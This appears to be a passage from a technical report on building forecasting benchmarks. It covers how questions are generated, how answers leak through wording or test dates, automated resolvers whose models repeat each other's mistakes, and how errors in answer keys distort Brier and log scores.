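Two tests outside forecasting report their costs in dollars. *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reason about what others know, spent $0.74 on each task generated but $9.70 on each task kept, because only about one in thirteen passed all the checks. *FinInteract* (2026), which tests how models handle ambiguous financial questions, spent $0.31 per accepted question, excluding human spot checks, with a yield of about 11%. Its candidates were cheap because most failed early. The model that wrote the questions often rejected a passage, at a cost of two cents, because it couldn't support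 a genuine ambiguity, and the verifier was rarely needed.

FutureSearch's pipeline does more work on questions it later rejects. Its refinement stage researched all 14,073 rough questions and wrote them up as full questions before any verifier could reject them.

Bosse and colleagues don't report a cost per question, but a rough estimate is possible. If each agent ran once on each item, the pipeline needed 2,500 runs to propose questions, 14,073 to refine them, and 56,292 to check them with four verifiers, or about 49 runs per accepted question. Liptay and colleagues later put the cost of a typical run of their forecasting agents at $0.15 to $0.50. At those prices, an accepted question would cost roughly $7 to $24. The true figure could be lower if the pipeline used cheaper models or shorter searches.

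FutureSearch maintains that writing these questions is far cheaper than forecasting them at an expert level, which is plausible if the experts are people who spend hours on each question. But FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts an automated forecast with a frontier model at about $1, well below the estimate for writing the question. The writing cost is easier to justify when many models answer the same questions. FutureSearch (2026) now compares nine forecasting systems on Bench to the Future 3, a set of 2,386 resolved questions.

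### Repairing questions instead of discarding them

Other builders write questions before the outcomes are known. Together AI, for example, has an agent read the front pages of a few major news sites and write questions about how the stories might turn out. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a more elaborate pipeline that uses FutureSearch's tools but starts from research papers and similar texts.

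Hillebrandt's pipeline filters much earlier. It splits a paper into chunks, writes ten rough questions for each, and keeps the best two. It then ranks the remaining questions by quality and by how useful and urgent a forecast would be, and refines only the top-ranked ones. For a paper on AI and cybersecurity, 5 of 75 rough questions reached refinement, and 3 of those became finished questions. Across six source texts, more than 300 rough questions produced 16 finished ones.

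Filtering rough questions early saves money, but it may discard a poorly worded question about an important event that could have been refined into a good one. FutureSearch's approach refines every rough question, which costs more.

The later checks are looser than FutureSearch's. A question needs only 60 out of 100 for clarity and a "probably yes" for resolvability. But one critic then reviews it as an expert would, and another looks for situations in which the criteria would fail, such as when a source stops publishing. If either finds a serious problem, another agent rewrites the question or recommends dropping it.

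Repairing flawed questions makes sense when good candidates are scarce. FutureSearch had 14,073 candidates, enough to discard a question with a missing definition, while a single research paper may contain only a few claims worth forecasting. But a rewrite can introduce new faults, and Hillebrandt's design does not repeat the clarity and resolvability checks on rewritten questions before forecasting.

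A full run over the six texts costs about $15 to $30, or $1 to $2 per finished question, including the forecasts. The most expensive setting costs around $20 per question. Hillebrandt's questions have deadlines in late 2027, so no one knows yet how many of them can be resolved.

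## Writing questions about events that have already happened

A builder who doesn't want to wait until late 2027 for scores can run a backtest. The backtest can start from any past date with good enough records, and each new model can answer the same questions. Liptay and colleagues ran one with FutureSearch's questions from autumn 2025. When they replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in an otherwise identical setup, the Brier score fell from 0.138 to 0.129. On a live benchmark, the newer model would have had to answer new questions, and its score would have taken months to arrive.

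The drawback is that the builder already knows what happened. This can affect which events they choose and how they word the questions, and a model may be able to work out answers from the choice or the wording.

### What the test date gives away

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose a time traveler from 2035 asks you whether we will find alien life before 2040, and offers to grade your answer on the spot. The answer must be yes, because if nobody had found any by 2035, the traveler would have to wait until 2040 to mark a "no" as correct.

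Their other example is a question that someone might have asked in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so by 2025 the question had an answer and looked suitable for a backtest. But her hundredth birthday would have been in April 2026, so a model that knew it was being tested in 2025 could deduce that the answer was no, because nobody could yet have confirmed a yes.

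Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using a question only if the builder could confirm every possible answer at the time of the test. The Queen Elizabeth question failed this rule in 2025 but has passed it since April 2026. In practice, builders should select questions whose deadlines have passed, rather than questions that have resolved. For example, if a builder has 100 questions about whether events will happen before 2036, and 15 of the events happen in the first year, keeping only the resolved questions leaves 15 questions whose answers are all yes.

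Real question sets have had this fault. Danny Halawi and colleagues compiled one in 2024 from questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early in this way. In PROPHET, a 2025 set, the test date made at least 10% of the questions trivial.

FABench's first release doesn't fully follow the rule either. All of its questions had resolved by mid-September 2026, but some had deadlines as late as the end of December. Wang and colleagues give "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" as an example of a Polymarket question. Polymarket questions had to resolve by September 16 to enter the set, and on that day nobody could have ruled out a release in the following two weeks, so this question could only have qualified by resolving yes. A late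 deadline doesn't always reveal the answer, since an agency may publish a figure early or an event may become impossible before its deadline. At least half of FABench's deadlines fell by about September 1, so most of the set probably doesn't have this problem.

### Questions written from the article that reports the answer

News articles are an obvious source for backtest questions, because an article that reports an event also supplies the answer. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) uses news articles to build Daily Oracle, a benchmark that tracks how models' accuracy falls as their training data ages. The benchmark gets new questions every day and had 31,510 for the years 2020 to 2024.

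For each day, the pipeline takes six articles, three at random and three on popular topics. One model summarizes what is new in each article. Another writes two yes-or-no questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and two multiple-choice questions. It then uses the article and the correct answer to write three wrong options for each multiple-choice question. A model scores each question from 0 to 2 on seven principles. Two of these are that nobody could have known the answer before the article appeared and that the question doesn't reveal the answer. A question needs at least 13 of the 14 possible points to be kept.

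Many of the accepted questions still contain details that a question writer could only have known in hindsight. One question was whether, in early November 2024, someone in Detroit would find a body in a trash can on one particular block of Omira Street, and the answer was yes. A sensible forecaster in October would have put the chance very close to zero and received a Brier score of almost 1, where 1 is the worst possible. But someone who knew how Dai and colleagues wrote their questions would have taken the improbable detail as good evidence that the event occurred, because nobody would think of asking about that block unless something had happened there. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this judgment subjective.

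Writing a "no" question for every "yes" question balances the base rate, but the wording can still hint at the answer. One sample question asks whether the prosecution's key witness in Donald Trump's hush money trial would "be someone other than Michael Cohen". The answer is no, and the odd phrasing suggests that the writer started from the fact that Cohen was the key witness and negated it. Other questions give away part of the event. One asks who would go on the injured list before a New York Mets game in May 2024, which reveals that somebody would. Wrong options can also be too easy to rule out, such as 149.5% in a question about how much Apple's shares would gain in the first half of 2024.

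Dai and colleagues had four people score 60 of the questions on the same seven principles. They agreed only loosely with each other, but their consensus matched the model's decision to accept or reject a question 85% of the time. This check could not have caught every problem, because the annotators judged one question at a time. For example, the phrase "someone other than" gives away the answer only if it appears mostly in questions with the same answer, which an annotator could not see from a single question.

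### Testing for shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a pattern in how questions are worded or selected that lets a model predict the answer without using the skill being tested. Paleka and colleagues looked for shortcuts by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to predict answers from the text of the questions alone. The model's original training data predated the events in the test, so if the questions had required real forecasting, it should have done little better than guessing.

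| Question set | Chance | Classifier's accuracy | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% | up to 73% |
| Daily Oracle, yes or no | 50% | over 80% | over 60% |
| Rebuilt pipeline, four options | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Manifold, yes or no | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus, yes or no | 50% | 55% | 10% |

The last column divides the classifier's gain over chance by the largest gain possible. An accuracy of 55% is barely better than guessing with two options, but more than twice the chance rate with four. The rebuilt pipeline used better prompts and a newer model, DeepSeek V3. These changes made the shortcuts much weaker, but the questions were still far easier to guess than those people had written in advance on Metaculus and Manifold.

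A builder can run the same test on another set:

1. Take the questions exactly as the tested models will see them, with any answer options but no documents.
2. Balance the answers, so that half of the yes-or-no questions resolve yes and each letter is correct equally often in multiple-choice questions.
3. Sort the questions by date, and use the earlier ones for training and the later ones for testing.
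4. Train a small model that is older than any event in the test portion.
5. Compare its accuracy with chance, and with its accuracy on questions that people wrote before the outcomes were known.

The test portion needs to be fairly large. With 300 yes-or-no questions, a classifier that only guesses will score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases, so a result like the one for Metaculus would be indistinguishable from guessing. If the set is too small, the builder can generate extra training questions with the same pipeline. To locate a shortcut in multiple-choice questions, the builder can retrain the classifier on the options alone. If it still does well, the shortcut is in the invented options.

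A high score doesn't prove that shortcuts inflated any published result. A language model that has never trained on similar questions may not use the pattern, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that it affected earlier claims. Shortcuts may also remain when the score is low, since a larger model may use patterns that a small classifier doesn't detect. They are more dangerous when a model trains on the questions, because training rewards any method that leads to the right answer.

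### Removing leaked answers

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* introduces OpenForesight, a set of questions for training forecasting models. DeepSeek V3 wrote the questions from news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, and Llama 4 Maverick filtered and edited them. The questions ask for a short answer, usually a name or place, so there are no answer choices that could hint at the correct one.

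| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions for each of 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Keep those that the article clearly answers | 295,274 |
| Keep the best one per article | 157,260 |
| Remove leaked answers | 150,500 |
| Remove questions with unsuitable answers, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep those resolving from January 2024 onward | 52,183 |

The writing model was explicitly instructed not to reveal the answers, but over 40% of the questions that survived selection contained the answer word for word in the title, background or resolution criteria. The editing model replaced the details that gave away the answer with general descriptions, which fixed about 90% of these cases. The team found the rest with a simple text search and discarded them.

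To measure the effect, the team trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. Training on another 30,000 questions, with leaked answers removed, made it better. The third version had only 10,000 questions, all of which had passed every filter, and gave higher accuracy and a better Brier score than the second. The team ran such comparisons on a validation set of 207 questions, where a model's accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

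A text search finds a leaked answer only if the exact words appear. One of OpenForesight's sample questions asks who would become Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko). If the background had mentioned that Ukraine was about to get its second female prime minister, the question would have passed the search but still revealed most of the answer. Editing also can't change which events the articles report. The question reveals that Ukraine would have a new prime minister by that date, which a forecaster at the time would also have had to predict.

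Late reporting can also leak answers. If an article describes something that happened weeks earlier, news published before the question's supposed resolution date may already contain the answer. For training questions, the team set the resolution date to the earlier of the article's date and a date suggested by the writing model, and let forecasters read only news published at least a month before that date.

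The team was stricter with its test set. It started with 1,000 questions written by a stronger model, o4-mini-high, and kept those that another model could answer with web search. That model also looked for the earliest date each answer was known, and the team dropped questions whose answers had come out too early. 302 questions remained after a manual review. The set took a lot of work and is still smaller than a single round of ForecastBench, but every step except the manual review is easy to automate.

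### Choosing events that were still undecided

A builder can start from what people were waiting for on a past date, instead of starting from known outcomes and removing traces of them from the questions. FABench does this with calendars and news from before July 1, 2026. A second agent checks that each question was still open on that date and reveals nothing published later. The pipeline looks up the answers only after this check.

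The agents wrote 292 candidate questions. Wang and colleagues released 254, discarded 31 and left 7 unresolved. Dropping questions without a clear answer could bias the set toward yes, because there is often less evidence when an event doesn't happen. The effect here is small, since FABench's base rate would fall only from 62.0% to 60.5% if all seven unresolved questions had turned out to be no.

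The first release also departed from the design by letting the agents search the open web when writing questions on geopolitics, sports, culture, weather and some health topics, so they could see outcomes while they wrote. For finance, economics, politics, technology and the remaining health questions, they used only sources dated before July 1. Leaving out health, 38 of 61 questions in the first group and 125 of 202 in the second resolved yes, which is 62% in each. There is therefore no sign that seeing the outcomes led the agents to prefer events that happened, but it could still have influenced the wording or the choice of events without changing the share that resolved yes.

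The base rate affects how to read the scores. A forecaster who gave every FABench question a 62% chance would get a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236, which is 51.5 on the Brier Index.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50.0 |
| Kimi K3 without search | 0.236 | 51.4 |
| Always 62% | 0.236 | 51.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without search | 0.202 | 55.0 |
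| GPT-6 Astra with search | 0.173 | 58.4 |

GPT-6 Astra, the best model with search, had 31% less squared error than always forecasting 50%, but only 27% less than always forecasting the base rate of 62%. Without search, Kimi K3 did no better than always forecasting 62%. Nobody could have known the exact base rate on July 1, but a model could have estimated it from FABench's earlier agent-written questions, which had almost the same base rate.

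A base rate can be high even if hindsight didn't influence the selection. For instance, FABench uses companies' own guidance as a threshold, and companies often beat it. The highest rate, 78%, was in technology, where many questions ask whether a product will come out on time. The requirement that questions resolve by mid-September may have favored yes answers there, as in the GPT-6 example.

### Collecting the evidence in advance

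Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2) avoids hindsight by using the questions that FutureSearch generated in autumn 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes. FutureSearch also saved an average of about 10,100 web pages per question while the questions were still open. A new model can research the questions in this frozen collection as if it were still October 2025.

Even here, Liptay and colleagues did some selection after the fact, cutting the set from 1,499 questions to 1,417. They removed questions with ambiguous criteria, doubtful answers or outcomes that people could have known before the question was posed, as well as those whose dates of writing, saving pages and resolving didn't fit together. These dates are easy to get wrong. In the question about a strike at Nigerian universities, the period began on October 15, but the forecasting agent read news from as late as October 21. If the union had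 called a qualifying strike in those six days, the agent could have read about it.

FutureSearch reports that 27.3% of the remaining questions resolved yes, down from about 29% in the full set. Unless the team also corrected some answers, well over half of the removed questions must have resolved yes. That would make sense if many of them asked about events that happened before the question was written or before the team saved the pages. On the reduced set, always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.198, while the best single agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131.

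### Filters that look at the answer

Filtering questions can introduce hindsight even when people asked them in advance. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang et al., 2026) built a backtest from 1,568 Polymarket events. To avoid trivial questions, it removed events for which the market already gave the eventual outcome a probability near 100%. However, this filter keeps events for which the market gave a probability near 100% to an outcome that did not occur.

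Suppose traders give 1,000 events a 95% chance each, the prices are accurate, and the filter counts 95% as nearly certain. About 950 of the events happen, and the filter removes them all. The 50 or so that remain are the ones that did not happen, so a forecaster who had learned to bet against extreme prices would score very well. The builder can avoid this by removing every event with an extreme price, whether or not the event happened.

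In Forecast-Dojo, the market still beat all 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested. Its Brier score, summed over all options, was 0.498, compared with 0.546 for the best model. The filter works against confident market prices, so the market's real lead may well be larger.

The opposite bias is also possible. Hindcast, another 2026 backtest, lets models research Polymarket questions in an archive of Reddit posts. According to Wang and colleagues, Hindcast keeps only markets for which the earlier posts strongly supported the side that later won. Real-world forecasters can't assume that the evidence points in the right direction, so a model that believes whatever it reads will do better on Hindcast than it should.

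### When a question set expires

A backtest question is usable only if the model can't find the answer in its search results or training data. Search is easier to control. Ordinary search engines let users restrict results by date, but the dates are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the organization that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize, which was announced in October.

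FABench therefore combines live search with an archive of news pages captured before the forecast date. A model checks each live page for information from after that date. It withheld 16% of the pages in about 302,600 checks. The archive doesn't depend on the questions, so Wang and colleagues can build a new question set for any past date it covers. The builder of a set like BTF-2 has to save the pages while the questions are open.

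Training data is harder to control, because it may include events after the model's stated cutoff. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and at first denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the exact date, November 15. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a possible meeting in articles published in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

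FABench leaves almost no gap between the stated cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5, June 2026, and the events it asks about, and several other models have no stated cutoff. Wang and colleagues argue that none of the models seems to know the outcomes, since the best score without search was only 55.0. This rules out widespread memorization, but even partial knowledge can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show why in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

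The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized the outcomes. Four of them still failed the check because they scored so much better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the situation just after their training ends than about later months. Claude Opus 5.5 had both the latest stated cutoff in FABench and the best score without search, and we can't determine from its score alone whether skill, fresher knowledge or leakage was responsible.

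Measuring leakage requires an outside reference. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at a known cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. Another option is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious under the simple comparison. A model's better accuracy on older questions is therefore not enough reason to discard a question set.

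Every fixed question set eventually expires for new models. BTF-2's last questions resolved in December 2025. By April 2026, Liptay and colleagues had reported that Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, seemed to use knowledge from after the forecast date. They note that their method requires new question sets from time to time. Epoch AI describes a version of its successor, BTF-3, with 1,907 questions, 392 of which have numeric answers.

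Renewing the set is also getting harder for long-term questions. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, about three months after its stated cutoff. On its release day, a backtest could use only questions asked and resolved within those three months. Year-long forecasts can't be tested this way until mid-2027, and by then its developer will probably have replaced the model.

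## Settling the answers automatically

Someone has to find out how each question turned out, whether it was written before or after the events. FutureSearch hired an expert who averaged 13 minutes per question. At that rate, resolving all 1,499 of its questions by hand would have taken about 325 hours. Bosse and colleagues instead used a *resolver*, a group of models that looks up the outcomes. They ran it from January 15 to 22, 2026, about two weeks after the last deadlines.

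Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro researched each question on the web, two with the same prompt and one with a different prompt. If all three agreed, their answer went into the *answer key*, the record of correct answers used to score every forecaster. If they disagreed, a fourth agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, acted as a tiebreaker.

The prompt told the agents to read the resolution criteria extremely literally and to look hard for the named source instead of stopping at a search snippet. Each agent had to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question and was looking for loopholes, and to include every link and search query it used. It then had to imagine that it had made one subtle mistake and say where. This helps a person find any mistakes, though it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

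The three agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions. When two of them agreed, the tiebreaker chose the majority answer 74% of the time. The final answer key had 436 yes answers, 1,058 no answers and 5 annulments.

### Why copies repeat each other's mistakes

Suppose each of three agents is wrong on 5% of questions. If their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong on only 0.7% of questions, and all three would be wrong on about one in 8,000. Copies of one model are unlikely to do this well because they have the same training, so they tend to run similar searches, open the same results and misread them in the same way. Running several copies corrects mistakes that vary from run to run, such as overlooking a page, but not mistakes that every copy makes.

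Changing the prompt helped a little. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102.

Disputed bets on Polymarket show that a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. The site sends disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, had five models with web search judge 259 of these cases, three times each. The best three matched the final ruling in 88% to 90% of cases. One of them, Qwen Max, gave the same answer all three times in 249 cases, but its majority answer differed from the ruling in 28. It therefore gave the same answer three times, contrary to the ruling, in at least 18 cases. Some of these rulings may themselves be wrong, since the disputes included debatable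 questions such as whether the jacket Volodymyr Zelenskyy wore to a NATO summit was a suit.

The same thing happens without web search. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 answers per question from OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1 on a graduate-level science test. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Having different models vote on an answer helps less when they make the same mistakes, which they often do. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. Each model was right 81% to 82% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. When DeepSeek's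 model was wrong, Meta's was wrong too in 77% of cases. The shared search results probably explain some of this overlap, since agents that search for themselves would at least sometimes find different pages. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer even on tests without shared search results. This was more common when the models came from the same developer or were both accurate.

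Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy in this version was seven points lower, at 76%. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed after the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which is far too few to explain the drop, although Kota blames confident models that talked others out of correct answers. The models must have given worse answers before the discussion began, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether discussion helps.

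### Wrong answers and missed annulments

The expert checked 100 questions and found four errors in FutureSearch's answer key. One yes should have been no, and one no should have been yes. The other two questions should have been annulled because they had no answer under their criteria, but the resolver recorded one for each.

More careful research would have corrected the two wrong answers. The permitted sources for the other two questions had not published the data needed to settle them, so the resolver needed to recognize this and annul those questions.

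The Gemini agents hardly ever chose to annul a question. All five annulments came from the Claude tiebreaker, and without it there would have been none. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini 3 Pro tends to take search snippets at face value without checking whether the criteria allow the source. For example, if a question permits only an agency's own table, and the agency never publishes it, a similar figure in a news story can look like an answer. The prompt may also have contributed, because the published version allows only true or false as the resolution, although it mentions elsewhere that a question may have to be annulled.

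The design made this worse, because the tiebreaker never received the 1,368 questions on which the Gemini agents agreed. At the expert's rate of three annulments in 100, the full set would have had about 45 annulments. Annulments are common even on platforms run by people. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a recent tournament for AI forecasters, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

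### Proving that something did not happen

When a question resolves no, it is usually because an event did not happen by the deadline, and there may be no document that says so. For a prominent event, an unsuccessful search is enough evidence. Bosse and colleagues note that we would certainly have heard if the US had attacked Greenland. But they also had a question about whether the EU or Italy would arrange financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable. Few journalists would report such a tender, and none would report that it hadn't been published, so an unsuccessful search is weaker evidence in that case.

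How much an unsuccessful search proves depends on how likely it was to find the event. Suppose an event had a 30% chance of happening, and a search never reports an event that didn't happen:

| Chance that the search misses the event if it happened | Chance that it happened, after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 70% | 23% |

In the last row, an agent that records "no" after finding nothing will be wrong almost a quarter of the time. Two more copies running the same search would add little evidence, since they would probably miss the event for the same reason.

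The question about Venezuela-related sanctions, which the Gemini agents got wrong after finding no reports of additions, was probably close to the last row. Answering it reliably required the list itself. Most agents at the time had trouble with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDFs. Bosse and colleagues saw these problems in almost every tool they had used, except OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser. Agents usually manage anyway because most facts appear in several places, although they sometimes misread the secondary sources.

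The same mistake can happen even when the data are easy to find. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. It did, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered no because no source showed the index crossing the threshold. They should have answered that they had no data for the period.

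Pages that change cause a different problem. FutureSearch asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from Safe Streets and Roads for All, a road-safety grant program, on its awards pages between October 15 and December 31. The resolver ran in January, when the live pages showed only their current contents. Gemini 3 Pro based its answer on a "last updated" date within the period, but such a date doesn't show what changed or what the page said before. Depending on its prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 either recognized that it couldn't verify the answer or found copies from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

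### What wrong keys do to scores

A perfect forecaster, who gives 100% to every event that happens and 0% to every other event, has a Brier score of 0 if the answer key is correct. If 5% of the key's answers are flipped, the forecaster gets the worst possible score of 1 on those questions and averages 0.05. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.25 with either key, so the errors shrink the difference between the two from 0.25 to 0.20.

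Errors in the answer key can also affect close rankings. On the yes-or-no questions of BTF-3, FutureSearch reports scores of 0.112 for its own best system and 0.116 for Claude Opus 5. Suppose the first gives an event 95%, the second gives it 80%, and the event happens. With the correct key, the first forecaster is ahead by 0.0375. If the key wrongly lists the answer as no, it is behind by 0.2625, a swing of 0.30. Averaged over 2,015 questions, one such error changes the gap by about 0.00015. It would take 27 of them, or 1.3% of the set, to erase the lead. Liptay and colleagues say that BTF-2 can detect differences of 0.004, the same size as this lead, but that statistical precision doesn't prevent errors in the key from changing the ranking.

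Wrong answer keys also reward forecasters for avoiding extreme probabilities. The effect is strongest under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is −ln of the probability given to the recorded answer. If the key wrongly records a yes, a forecaster who gave the event 1% gets a penalty of 4.6. The penalty is 6.9 at 0.1% and infinite at zero. Under the Brier score, the penalty never exceeds 1.

Paleka and colleagues calculate how far a forecaster should stay from 0 and 100% if the true chances are spread evenly between them and a share *e* of the answers is flipped at random. Suppose the forecaster knows the true chances but raises every probability below some limit *t* to *t*, and lowers every probability above 1 − *t* to 1 − *t*. The questions below the limit have an average true chance of *t*/2. After the flips, the key says yes for a share

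(1 − *e*)(*t*/2) + *e*(1 − *t*/2) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(*t*/2)

of them. The best single probability for a group of questions is the share of them recorded as yes, so this has to equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*).

By symmetry, the same limit applies at the other end.

| Share of answers flipped | Best range of probabilities | Average penalty when reporting true chances | Average penalty with the limits |
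|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8% to 96.2% | 0.520 | 0.519 |
| 5% | 9.1% to 90.9% | 0.550 | 0.545 |

These error rates are realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1% to 5% for answers settled through web search. The gain from hedging is small here because few of the true probabilities are extreme. It would be larger on a set of questions with many near-certain outcomes. The Brier score has the same problem in a milder form. If an event is impossible but there is a 5% chance that the answer key wrongly lists it as "yes", a forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0475, slightly better than the 0.05 for the correct forecast of 0%.

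The formula assumes that wrong answers go equally in both directions, but a resolver that treats missing reports as a no makes mistakes only toward no. Suppose a type of event has a true chance of 40%, and the resolver misses a quarter of the events that happen. The answer key records a yes only 30% of the time, so a forecaster who always says 30% beats one who correctly says 40% by 0.01 per question. Adding questions wouldn't correct this ranking and would make it look more certain.

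In FutureSearch's set, the models' average forecasts were well above the share of yes answers. Missed events probably explain little of this gap, because the expert found just one wrongly recorded no in 100 questions.

### Scoring forecasts without any answers

Some forecasts can be judged before anyone knows the outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) generates logically related questions and measures whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another.

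Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. At those odds, a ticket that pays $1 if a party loses costs 40 cents. Buying one against each party costs 80 cents and pays at least $1, because at least one of them must lose. That guarantees a profit of at least 20 cents, so the two probabilities can't both be right.

The paper uses a similar measure based on a simulated market whose prices move as people trade. If only these two parties can win, the trader does best by moving both prices from 60% to 50%. This earns ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 on the party that wins and ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the one that loses, for a profit of 0.041 either way. For any probabilities *a* and *b* given to an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

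−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

The profit is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. A profit of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, and probabilities of 50% and 60% would give a profit of about 0.01.

A model produces the checks by rewriting ordinary forecasting questions as opposites, paraphrases and combinations, and another model call confirms that the questions have the intended logical relationship. The forecaster answers each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the checks on opposites when the questions came from forecasting platforms.

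Forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores. The strongest correlation, 0.92, was for a check that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. But for a check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to one, the correlation was 0.60 on questions from forecasting platforms and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. The team compared only about a dozen forecasters, and better models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

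Passing a consistency check proves very little about a forecaster's accuracy, although a failure does prove that at least one forecast is wrong. Giving the Democrats 90% and the Republicans 10% passes the check whichever party is really ahead, and answering 50% to every question passes the checks for opposites and paraphrases. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, the adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but were not reliably more accurate.

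Consistency checks are most useful for questions that a resolver can't settle yet. The team made 3,000 checks from questions that resolve in 2028, and anyone can already use them to look for contradictions in a new model's forecasts.

### Making answers easier to settle

For questions that do need an answer, much of the work should happen before the deadline. The resolution criteria can name a fallback source, which might have saved some of the questions that the expert annulled. The fallback has to measure the same thing as the first source. Bosse and colleagues note in their forecasting prompt that the data site Trading Economics put Ukrainian debt at 1.84 billion hryvnias while the International Monetary Fund put it at 7 billion, because they used different definitions, so a threshold chosen for one source would make no sense for the other.

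The builder should also save the source page when the question opens and again at the deadline. With two saved copies of the sanctions list, a program could have counted the additions without searching. Saved copies of the grant pages would have shown whether any awards were listed. The Wayback Machine is less dependable because it may not have copies from the right dates. Wang and colleagues keep the evidence for each outcome in FABench, and this also lets others check the answer key later.

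Disagreement between resolvers is a good reason to have a person resolve the question. In Kota's experiment, the majority answer was right 88% of the time when all three models agreed, but only 58% when they split. Unanimous answers with high stated confidence were right 98% of the time and covered 47% of the questions. At 13 minutes each, a person could resolve FutureSearch's 131 disputed questions in about 28 hours, although disputed questions probably take longer than average.

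These questions are harder to pick out in advance. Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from the rules alone which Polymarket questions would end in a dispute, and the best was right only 57% of the time on a set where guessing would give 50%. A builder therefore has to let the resolver try to answer the questions first. Replacing one of the three Gemini agents with a different model would probably reveal more disagreements at a similar cost. A person should also check any "no" answer that rests only on a failed search for an obscure event, even if every agent agrees.

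## Generating tests whose answers are already known

A test of chemistry or reading needs no resolver, but its answer key needs support from something more reliable than the generator's memory. Otherwise the test is of little use for measuring a model that knows more than the generator. Questions written from memory also tend to be easy. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom et al., 2024) reports that ChatGPT scored over 97% on an earlier test of this kind, but only about 60% on *AutoBencher*'s questions, which were generated with the help of documents and code.

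The support for an answer can come from a document, a program or a written marking guide.

| Source of the answer | How to check it | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| A document | Find the passage that supports the answer | The passage doesn't quite support it, or the question makes no sense without the document |
| A program | Run it again, or solve the problem another way | It solves a different problem from the one intended |
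| A marking guide applied by a model | Have people mark a sample with the same guide | The guide is vague, or the model applies it differently from people |

### From a document to questions

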